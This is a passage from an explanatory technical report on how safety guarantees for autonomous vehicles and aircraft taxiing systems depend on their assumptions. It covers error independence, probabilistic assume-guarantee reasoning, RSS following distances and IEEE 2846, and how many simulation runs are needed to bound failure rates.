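All these calculations multiply the probabilities of errors in successive images. Suppose a camera system gets 10% of its images wrong, and a vehicle leaves its lane only after three wrong images in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if one cause, such as a low sun, spoils all three images, the probability can be as high as 0.1. The error rate for single images is 10% in both cases, so an engineer can't tell which case applies from a table of results for single images.

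The Markov chains for TaxiNet treat every image as a new random draw that depends only on the aircraft's current state and, in the later study, on the light. But real images taken moments apart share the same sun, lens and shadows, including the aircraft's own shadow, which is the suspected cause of TaxiNet's trouble on cloudless afternoons.

The hand calculation for TaxiNet multiplied 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172, which treats the three wrong commands as independent. If the same shadow caused all three, the aircraft could leave the taxiway with a probability of up to 0.172, about 19 times the calculated value.

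Separating bright and dark images removes part of the problem. Suppose that half of all runs are bright, with 1% of the images wrong, and half are dark, with 19% wrong. The average is still 10%. The probability that three given images in a row are all wrong is (0.01³ + 0.19³)/2, or about 0.0034. A pooled model gives 0.001, which is too low by a factor of more than three. The pooled model of Watson and colleagues chooses the lighting again at every step. Their separate models avoid this, but they still treat the errors within each scenario as independent. Rain on the lens or worn paint on the taxiway could spoil many images in a row in either kind of light.

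The same independence assumption affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to their model. A check on the network's internal values rejects images that TaxiNet is likely to get wrong. The system then takes a new image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The check rejected 17.9% of the test images. On the rest, TaxiNet's accuracy for the heading was 76%, up from 70% without the check. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if a dirty lens causes one rejection, it may also cause the next nine, so the system could abort much more often than the model predicts.

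An engineer can avoid assuming independence by using a cruder calculation. If each image violates a worst-case assumption with a probability of at most q, then the probability of at least one violation in n images is at most n × q, however the errors cluster. If a worst-case proof shows that the system cannot fail while the assumption holds, n × q also bounds the probability of failure. For q = 1 in a million and 600 images, or one minute at ten images per second, the bound is 0.06%. But TaxiNet violates the assumption in one in four images in the state "right, nose right", and at that rate the bound reaches 100% after four images. The method therefore needs a network that very rarely violates the assumption.

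### Assume-guarantee rules with probabilities

The assume-guarantee rule itself can also include probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2013), in *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking*, extended the triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ so that both A and P can be statements about probabilities. The basic rule keeps its form:

from "M2 satisfies A with probability at least a" and "if A holds with probability at least a, M1 ensures P with probability at least p", conclude that M1 ‖ M2 satisfies P with probability at least p.

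Their main example consists of a sensor and a device. When the sensor detects a fault, it should send a warning and then a shutdown signal, but it omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly if it gets the warning, and does so 90% of the time if it doesn't. Let A be the statement that the warning comes before the shutdown signal. The sensor satisfies A with probability 0.8. If A holds with probability at least 0.8, the device fails to power down correctly with probability at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The system therefore powers down correctly with probability at least 0.98.

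Checking the second premise is hard because a model usually leaves some choices open, such as the order in which components act. A strategy is a rule for making these choices. The program has to look for a strategy under which A is probable enough but P is not. It can't check A and P separately, since each might fail under a different strategy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues reduced this search to linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, and verified some systems that were too large to check as a whole.

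The rule requires the engineer to supply suitable assumptions and a probabilistic model of each component. For requirements beyond safety, each component must keep taking steps forever. The random choices of different components must also be independent, because the definition of the combined system multiplies their probabilities. If the fault that suppresses the sensor's warning also jams the device every time, the system powers down correctly only 80% of the time, rather than the 98% calculated by assuming independence.

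### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends the rules to two kinds of uncertainty.

In the first, a probability has a fixed but unknown value. The rule is still sound for all values that satisfy both premises, but it may miss some safe ones. In one example with two unknown probabilities, the split proof covers values of up to 0.1 for one of them, whatever the other is. Analyzing the whole system raises this limit to 0.111.

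In the second, engineers know only a range for each probability, and the value may change from step to step within that range. The rule can fail here. Suppose a component goes left with probability q, between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise goes right. An accident happens if it goes left the first time and right the second time. If q must be the same both times, the probability of an accident is q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25. But when another component runs alongside, the two occasions can belong to different states of the combined system, and q may have a different value in each. With q = 0.9 the first time and q = 0.1 the second time, the probability of an accident is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the limit of 0.25 proved for the component alone would be false for the system.

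Mertens and colleagues prove that the rule is sound for safety properties under two conditions. The analysis of each component must allow each probability to depend on everything that has happened so far, and the set of possible probabilities must have no gaps. If a probability can be 0.1 or 0.9 but nothing in between, the rule can give a guarantee of 0.8 when the true value is only 0.55. The rule can also fail with a common shortcut that computes a separate range for each outcome of the combined system, because this ignores how the outcomes depend on one another.

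Confidence intervals for a camera's error rates are ranges of this kind. The errors don't have to be independent, as long as the error rate stays within its range whatever has happened before. If the range is 5% to 10%, three errors in a row still have a probability of at most 0.001. But if a low sun makes a third error certain after the first two, the range has to extend to 100%, so the engineer has to use a worst-case analysis for those images.

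## What do published safety guarantees assume, and how openly do they say so?

All the proofs so far, whether they rule out failures completely or bound their probability, are about models. A manufacturer or regulator wants to know about a particular aircraft or car. To apply a proof to that machine, we have to assume that the machine and its surroundings match the model in every way that matters to the proof.

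### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this link as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the model, x is material from the design stage, such as training data, and Ĝ is the guarantee proved about them. On the right, w is the real system, e is its environment and G is the guarantee about the machine. The assumption A concerns m, x, w and e, together written u. The formula means that if the guarantee about the model holds, and the assumption about how model and reality correspond is true, then the guarantee about the machine also holds.

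For the car that brakes for an obstacle, A includes the condition that the real brakes and road allow a deceleration of 5 m/s², which no calculation with the equations can establish.

In the basic assume-guarantee rule, the assumption A describes another component, and a second proof can show that A holds. Li and colleagues point out that most formal work likewise treats assumptions as statements to be proved, not as a link between the mathematics and the outside world. Their example is the assumption that the data a system meets in operation follow the same distribution as its training data. Nobody can prove this in advance, but a test can show it to be false, and they require every assumption to be falsifiable in this way. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, since no observation could contradict it.

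### What 104 papers assume

To find out what researchers actually assume, the group read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking or correcting a system while it operates. The group extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in three steps:

1. They searched each paper for guarantees, for the stated or implied assumptions behind them, and for any remark on what happens if an assumption fails. Phrases such as "given" and "provided that" counted as well as "assume".
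2. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "sensing" or "timing", and each guarantee one or more of nine.
3. They sorted the 14 assumption tags into four categories.

Since an assumption can have several tags, the 423 assumptions have 637 tags between them. The percentages are shares of these tags:

| Category | Share | Most common tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | Form of the mathematical model (35.5%), its fit to the real system (14.3%) |
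| External constraints | 19.0% | Fixed tools and data, such as simulators and risk maps (10.0%), environment and other agents (7.1%) |
| Physical | 18.7% | Permitted starting or operating states (6.0%) |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | |

Safety is the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception assumptions are less prominent behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of performance or feasibility, even though safety would seem to depend heavily on what a system can perceive. The group gives a safety proof by Yang and Ozay (2021) as an example of how to state a perception assumption. The proof assumes that a sensor misses at most k of any m consecutive measurements, which an engineer can check against a recording.

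Assumptions about neural networks are rarer still. The two tags for them, both in the modelling category, make up about 4% of all tags. When a paper states such an assumption, it is usually a property from training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Most papers with a network in the control loop treat it as a generic mathematical function. If the system later fails, a reader can't tell whether anyone examined the network's behaviour.

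Many safety guarantees also hold only if the system starts in certain states. The racing-car proof by Ivanov and colleagues, for example, has narrow preconditions. Such guarantees are valid, but safety guarantees from two methods may cover entirely different starting states, and a user may mistake a local result for a general one.

Papers often state random errors as fixed bounds. Only 14.1% of the elements the group needed to write the assumptions as formulas involved probability or statistics. "The error is at most 2 metres" could describe a physical limit of the sensor or mean that 99% of the measured errors were smaller. These are very different assumptions, and readers can't tell from the bound alone which one the researchers made.

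Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Researchers should say whether a guarantee depends on the starting state, and if so, describe the permitted set and how the result changes with its size.
- They should state what they need from sensors and perception, such as limits on noise, delay and missed measurements, and show what happens when these limits are tightened or relaxed.
- They should report basic properties of each network, including its operating domain, and test whether the guarantee survives when only the network changes.
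- They should separate two kinds of chance, in the form Pr[ Pr[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ. The inner probability is over runs of the system and the outer one is over the data collected beforehand.

With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the last formula means that if engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a system that meets its guarantee in at least 99.9% of runs.

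The survey's tagging relied on judgement, and the group double-coded only 10–20% of the sample. They concede that the largest tag, for the form of the model, may include assumptions that belong under sensing or neural networks. Their search favoured papers with explicit guarantees, which probably over-represents modelling, and they suggest that page limits may explain some omissions. The figures are good evidence of which assumptions researchers write down, but weaker evidence of which they overlook. For example, a share of tags can't show how many papers needed a perception assumption and left it out, since a paper about a system without a camera may not need one.

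### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving technology company Mobileye, states its assumptions about other drivers as numbers. It proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that puts the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical form. Under these rules, a car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

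RSS guarantees that a car will never cause an accident, as long as other road users stay within certain limits. The car can still be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it.

For the first rule, the cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues assumed that the car in front never brakes. RSS assumes only that it brakes no harder than a stated maximum. The formula for the safe distance uses these quantities:

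- v and w, the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- ρ, the response time of the rear car;
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b, the least it brakes afterwards;
- B, the most the front car brakes.

The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The front car stops after w²/(2B). The gap at the start must make up the difference:

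d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. It is enough to compare the positions at standstill if the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is always the slower one, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes, reaching 21 m/s, and then needs 441/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 metres.

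If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the safe distance rises to 45.4 metres. A car that follows at 42 metres is provably safe under one assumption and not under the other, although nothing about the car has changed. The other numbers matter even more:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
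| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Rear car responds after 1 second | 56.5 m |

RSS turns the distance into a guarantee by prescribing a response when the gap becomes too small. The rear car may accelerate by at most a for the response time, then must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It may not set off while the gap is unsafe. The proof is by induction. From any safe moment, either the gap stays safe forever or it first becomes too small at some moment. The response then brings the car back to a safe gap, or to a standstill, without a collision, and the argument repeats. A later study, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), formalised the model in KeYmaera X, the prover that Teuber's group used, and proved that it prevents collisions in the direction of travel.

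Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state openly that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and that for this rule they assume nobody drives backwards. The formula is also correct only if the front car brakes harder than the rear car, but this condition is easy to miss because it appears in the middle of the proof and not in the result. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can otherwise miss collisions that happen while both cars are still moving. The calculated stopping positions put the rear car safely behind the front car, even though it would have had to pass through the front car to get there. They published a corrected formula.

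### A standard without numbers

In April 2022 IEEE, an association of engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions. It lists what a safety model has to assume about other road users in common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. IEEE (2022) gives the example of a human driver following another car, who expects any braking that is "reasonably foreseeable" but not the hardest braking theoretically possible. The standard defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

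For car-following, the standard requires a single assumption, that the road user in front brakes no harder than some maximum, which is B in the RSS formula. The standard does not set a value for B. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) observes that the standard also leaves open how the operating domain should affect the assumptions.

IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors, and IEEE's working group says plainly that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. This is a large omission for a car that relies on cameras. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if a car fails to detect the vehicle in front, nobody can guarantee that it will obey even the first RSS rule. The standard makes assumptions about other drivers explicit, but not the assumptions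 about sensing and perception that Li's group seldom found in research papers.

The assumptions behind a guarantee still need numerical values. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) took theirs from almost three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. They found 328 cases of a car following another vehicle and used the hardest braking they observed as the limit. It was only 2.01 m/s², less than the 2.46 m/s² they measured for cyclists.

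With this value for B and the other numbers from the example, the original RSS formula gives a safe distance of zero. The rear car now brakes harder than the front car, which is one of the cases the formula gets wrong. The true minimum is about 1.5 metres, because the rear car gains half a metre during its response time and another metre before the speeds are equal. Cars on a public road can brake several times as hard, so either distance would be reckless there. Three hours is too small a sample for its maximum to show what is foreseeable.

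The maximum pedestrian speeds in the literature that IEEE reviewed vary just as widely, from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s (45 km/h) for running. IEEE has since added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, for finding and checking values.

### Who should choose the numbers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set the model's parameters. The rear car can't know how hard the car in front can brake, so the model assumes a maximum, B. A higher B makes the model more reliable, but at the extreme the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would stop traffic from flowing normally. They regard the choice of B as a question of what road users may expect of one another, which mathematics can't settle.

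The main objection is that no fixed set of numbers suits all conditions. Koopman and colleagues list reasons why the front car might brake harder than expected, such as better tyres or upgraded brakes, and reasons why the rear car might brake less well, such as worn or overheated brakes, a downhill slope or a bend. Both can happen at once. On a snowy road, the front car's wheels may be on a cleared track while the rear car's wheels, slightly to one side, are on ice. For two cars at 25 m/s, the researchers calculated these safe distances, with g for the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²:

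| Front car brakes at up to | Rear car brakes at 0.05 g or more | At 0.3 g or more | At 0.6 g or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 621 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.6 g | 674 m | 78.8 m | 19.3 m |
| 1 g | 695 m | 100 m | 40.5 m |
| No limit | 727 m | 132 m | 72.4 m |

A car that always assumes the worst would have to stay more than 700 metres behind the next one, even on a dry summer day, while one that assumes dry asphalt would follow much too closely on ice. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), studies of real traffic show that parameters matching average human driving can be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

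One reply is that every driver accepts some risk of this kind. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that to rule out every rear-end collision, a car would have to assume that the car ahead brakes like a racing car, and nobody would want to ride in a car that did so. Weast would adjust the parameters to what people in each place consider safe driving. The last RSS rule offers some protection if another driver exceeds the limits, because it still requires the car to swerve or brake if that would prevent a crash. These are reasonable arguments for using limits, but they don't show that any particular limit is right.

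Koopman and colleagues' more technical reply is to divide the operating domain into many small regions, such as "dry, flat motorway" and "icy hill", each with its own limits and proof. The car would estimate which region it is in and keep the distance required there. The guarantee within each region is as strict as before, but the choice of region is now uncertain. Engineers can describe that uncertainty with probabilities and make the car more cautious when, for example, the temperature is near freezing. The researchers acknowledge that uncertainty remains. The method also helps only if the car can tell the regions apart, and a car often can't detect a patch of ice before reaching it.

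Another objection is that RSS takes perception for granted. Weast accepts that the guarantee requires the car to perceive all other road users accurately, and proposes two separate sensing systems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. If each has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, both would fail together only once in 100 million hours. As with TaxiNet's successive errors, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, but heavy snow could affect both systems at once.

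These replies come from people with a stake in RSS. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, and co-wrote the 2019 analysis with two others. Intel funded that analysis, but the most detailed objections come from it.

The parameters also affect who gets blamed for a crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that replays a simulated conflict with a reference driver in place of the car under test, to see whether a competent driver would have handled it. The study uses three reference drivers, RSS and two models associated with UN rules for automated lane-keeping, because the assumptions built into a single one might determine the verdict.

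In January 2022, IEEE knew of only two of these numbers in regulations. The UN lane-keeping rules treat braking by the automated system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation allowed developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². If the front car in the earlier example braked no harder than these limits, the safe distances would be 25.4 and 45.4 metres respectively.

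In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than on a single performance figure. This gives manufacturers room to justify their own assumptions. A manufacturer that assumes other cars will brake more gently can let its own car follow more closely, and its proof will be just as mathematically valid. Whoever assesses the safety case therefore has to examine the assumed values as well as the proof.

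## What can simulation testing show, and how many runs does it take?

A safety case can also rest on test results, and simulation is the cheapest way to produce them in large numbers. Engineers can simulate a complete system, including a perception network with millions of parameters, without a specification for the network. They only need to recognise when the whole vehicle does something wrong. The number of runs they need depends on how rare the failures are, not on the size of the network.

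### How a campaign works

A simulation campaign needs a simulator, a distribution of situations, a pass criterion and a count of failures.

The distribution determines which situations occur and how often. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes three levels of detail for specifying a situation. Engineers begin with words, such as "the car ahead brakes". They turn these into ranges and probabilities, for example speeds of 10 to 30 m/s and gaps of 20 to 80 metres. For each run, a program draws one concrete situation, such as a speed of 22 m/s and a gap of 41 metres.

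The simulator then runs the closed loop with computed sensor readings and a model of the vehicle. The simulated road users must also react to the tested car. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, describes replayed recordings as insufficient because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to what the tested car does.

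Each run either meets the pass criterion or fails it. For a taxiing aircraft, the criterion could be staying within one of Boeing's limits on the distance from the centre line.

Engineers can repeat a failed run exactly, changing one thing at a time to find the cause. Fremont's group traced TaxiNet's erratic estimates to shadows this way.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose that each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, an engineer looks for the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

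(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After n runs without a failure, the engineer can claim that p is at most 3/n. The 95% describes the test procedure, not the system, and means that if p were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of such campaigns would have produced a failure. With one failure in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

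| Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 3,000 runs |
| 1 in a million runs | 3 million runs |
| 77 injuries per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years |

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem for software in aircraft and nuclear plants in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is an even stricter target than the last one in the table. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure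 would still take an average of 114 years.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for cars. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could demonstrate an acceptable injury rate by driving, at least if the cars performed perfectly, but could not demonstrate an acceptable death rate before releasing the cars to the public.

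Neither calculation uses what engineers know about a system before they test it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a car without precautions that already justify some confidence. Suppose that a car's failure rate is either negligible or one in a million runs. If engineers are already 90% sure that it is negligible, about 750,000 runs without a failure raise their confidence to 95%. If they start at 50%, they need 2.9 million, almost as many as the 3/n rule requires. As the post also points out, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after testing depends heavily on what the engineers could justify beforehand.

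The figures in years are for real vehicles in real time, but a simulator can run many copies at once. A million copies would complete three billion hours in about four months. At 25 miles per hour, that is 75 billion miles, and Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles. The largest operators can therefore now approach the required number of runs, but those runs would measure the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road.

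### Measuring a failure rate

When failures do occur, engineers can estimate how often. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent runs that is always enough, whatever the true rate. To come within ε of that rate with confidence 1 − δ, they need:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.01 at 95% confidence takes ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445, runs. Halving the error takes four times as many.

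Simulation is very good at measuring high failure rates. TaxiNet left the runway in 9.1% of about 4,000 runs. If the runs were independent draws, the formula gives a range of about 7% to 11% for the true rate in the simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds, so about 33 hours of simulated taxiing was enough to show that the system was far from ready.

An error of 0.01 is much too large for rare failures, because it can't distinguish a system that fails once in 200 runs from one that fails once in a billion. Engineers need an error that is small relative to the failure rate, and how small they can make it depends on how many failures they see. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value requires seeing about 96 failures. At the US traffic death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

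A long campaign can also miss a fault completely. If a fault causes a failure once in a million runs, the probability that it stays hidden for 100,000 runs is:

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905.

A fault that causes a failure once in a million runs has about a 90% chance of going unseen in 100,000 runs. Suppose a system has 1,000 such faults, each triggered by a different rare situation. It fails about once in 1,000 runs, so 100,000 runs produce roughly 100 failures. Even if the engineers repair every fault they find, about 905 remain, and the failure rate drops by less than a tenth.

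### Making rare failures common

Since most runs are uneventful, researchers have developed methods that spend more of them on dangerous situations and correct the result afterwards.

Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and gives each resulting failure less weight. Suppose that the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 100,000 runs, and that the tested car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The crash rate is then one in a million. An engineer can make the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs and weight each crash by the ratio of the real probability of hard braking to the artificial one, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 include hard braking and about 50 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, again one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce as many crashes.

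The engineer has to know how often hard braking occurs, because any error in that number carries over to the result. The engineer also has to know which conditions cause crashes. Suppose sun glare causes two further crashes per million runs, without any hard braking. The 500 runs without hard braking would include such a crash in only one campaign out of 1,000. The other 999 campaigns would produce estimates of about one failure per million runs, when the true rate is three. The method is still correct on average, because the exceptional campaign produces an estimate that is far too high, but this doesn't help an engineer who runs only one campaign. Choosing which conditions to make more frequent becomes harder as the number of uncertain quantities grows. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) applies a version of the method called deep importance sampling to autonomous vehicles.

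Splitting divides the path to an accident into stages. If the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 metres in 1% of runs, then below 5 metres in 1% of those, and 1% of those end in a collision, the collision rate is again one in a million. The engineer saves the state of the simulation whenever the gap crosses a threshold, then restarts from the saved states many times with new random events. With 10,000 runs per stage, about 100 reach the next one each time, so 30,000 partial runs replace the tens of millions of full runs that ordinary sampling would need for similar precision. Splitting works if danger builds up gradually and the engineer has a measure, such as the gap, that tracks it. If the network suddenly fails to detect a stationary lorry while the gap is still large, the early stages do not indicate the danger, and splitting saves little.

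With learned adversarial traffic, a trained program chooses which dangerous events to add. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers on data from real traffic. These drivers behave normally most of the time, but at critical moments they are more likely than real drivers to make a dangerous manoeuvre. A correction like the one in importance sampling then recovers the natural crash rate. Critical moments are so rare in real traffic that a network trained on all of it learns very slowly, so the team removed the uncritical moments from the training data.

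Feng and colleagues report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tried it with a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, using augmented reality to surround the car with simulated traffic. If the same speed-up applied to a target of one failure per billion hours, the three billion hours would shrink to between 30,000 and three million, but they did not demonstrate it for a target that strict. The correction also depends on the traffic data giving the right probabilities for very rare manoeuvres. The method targets dangers created by other road users, so it is not designed to find a camera that fails in low sun on an empty road.

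### Searching for failures

A search program looks for failures without estimating how likely they are. It scores each run, for example by the smallest distance to an obstacle, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Some programs imitate evolution by randomly varying the most dangerous situations found so far, and others use reinforcement learning.

Hodge and colleagues generate test scenarios with language models that run on a laptop. One model writes scenarios based on the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. A simulator runs the revised scenarios, and the program then writes either variations on one that came close to a failure or a new scenario. They report that this method found more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with, and note that random sampling does not target edge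 cases.

A search can reveal a serious fault in a few dozen runs, and one failure proves that the system can fail in the simulator. But if a search finds no failure, the 3/n rule can't be used to bound p, because the search selects situations by their scores instead of sampling them as they occur in real life. With 10,000 random runs and no failures, the rule would show that p is below 0.03%, but 10,000 search runs that all end up in heavy rain can't be used to estimate the failure rate in clear weather.

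The scores can also lead the program away from a fault. If a network misreads one particular pattern of shadows but handles all similar patterns well, the situations around the fault score as safe, and nothing in those scores directs the program toward it. Engineers can check a search by planting known faults to see whether it finds them, but faults nobody has thought of may be harder to find.

### When does a simulated rate apply to a real vehicle?

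A failure rate measured in simulation applies to a real vehicle only if the tests sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in actual use, the simulator accurately reproduces how the vehicle and its surroundings behave, and the vehicle runs the same software that was tested.

How often each condition appears in the simulations can matter more than the number of runs. Watson's group calculated that TaxiNet's failure probability was 0.030 in bright runs and 0.551 in dark ones. With those probabilities, a campaign in which a tenth of the runs are dark gives an overall failure rate of 8.2%. If three tenths of real taxiing takes place in the dark, the real rate is 18.6%. Adding more runs with the same mixture would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

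Software changes whenever developers fix a bug or retrain a network, and clean runs from the old version do not automatically count for the new one. Reliability growth models try to use the old record by extending the trend from one version to the next. Butler and Finelli tested this idea on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

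A network can change even without retraining. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies that test autonomous vehicles, quotes a participant who said that, in their experience, a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. Participants described rerunning the simulations after this step.

### The gap between simulator and road

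The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator that makes driving easier than it really is creates false confidence, because failures of the real system never appear in it. Conversely, only some of the failures that engineers find in simulation also happen on the physical vehicle.

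Let g be the probability that the simulator shows a pass where the real vehicle would fail. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus g. More runs reduce the uncertainty about the simulated rate but leave g unchanged. If g is one in 10,000, even a billion clean runs can't show that the real failure rate is below about one in 10,000.

Engineers can measure g by repeating simulated situations with a real vehicle, but the 3/n rule also applies to this comparison. After 3,000 matched tests without such a discrepancy, they can claim only that g is at most one in 1,000. To show that g is at most one in a billion, they would need about as many real tests as the simulator was meant to replace.

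The size of the gap depends on what the engineers want to test. The participants in *In the Driver's Seat* thought that a simulator good enough for testing planning and control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because simulators simplify how materials, reflections and weather affect real sensors. They considered the problem unresolved despite better simulation techniques. Simulation is therefore least suited to testing a system like TaxiNet, whose failures come from perception.

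Engineers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four kinds of test: software alone in a simulator, a real vehicle connected to a simulated world, a real vehicle in mixed real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. The first two simplified important aspects of motion and sensing. The mixed surroundings gave the system more realistic images while keeping the tests safe. The researchers also found conditions under which a failure in one kind of test does not occur in another, and traced these differences to steering and braking, perception, or driving behaviour.

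Other methods build the simulated world from recordings or generate it with AI. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates realistic driving scenes (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation*, 2026). Such a simulator can produce situations that no car has recorded. But it is a learned component without a specification, so engineers also have to test how closely it matches real driving.

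### How driverless cars combine simulation and mileage

Waymo uses simulation mainly to predict whether a release is ready before deploying it, and road data mainly to check those predictions afterwards (Waymo, 2025). It simulates rare events that would be difficult to test in real traffic, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a motorway. A separate AI system looks for bad driving in both the simulated and the real miles. The company says that nothing can replace driving without a human in the car, because this reveals situations that simulations can oversimplify.

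By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of street in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

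The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Its cities get little or no snow, so the results do not apply to a city with icy winters.

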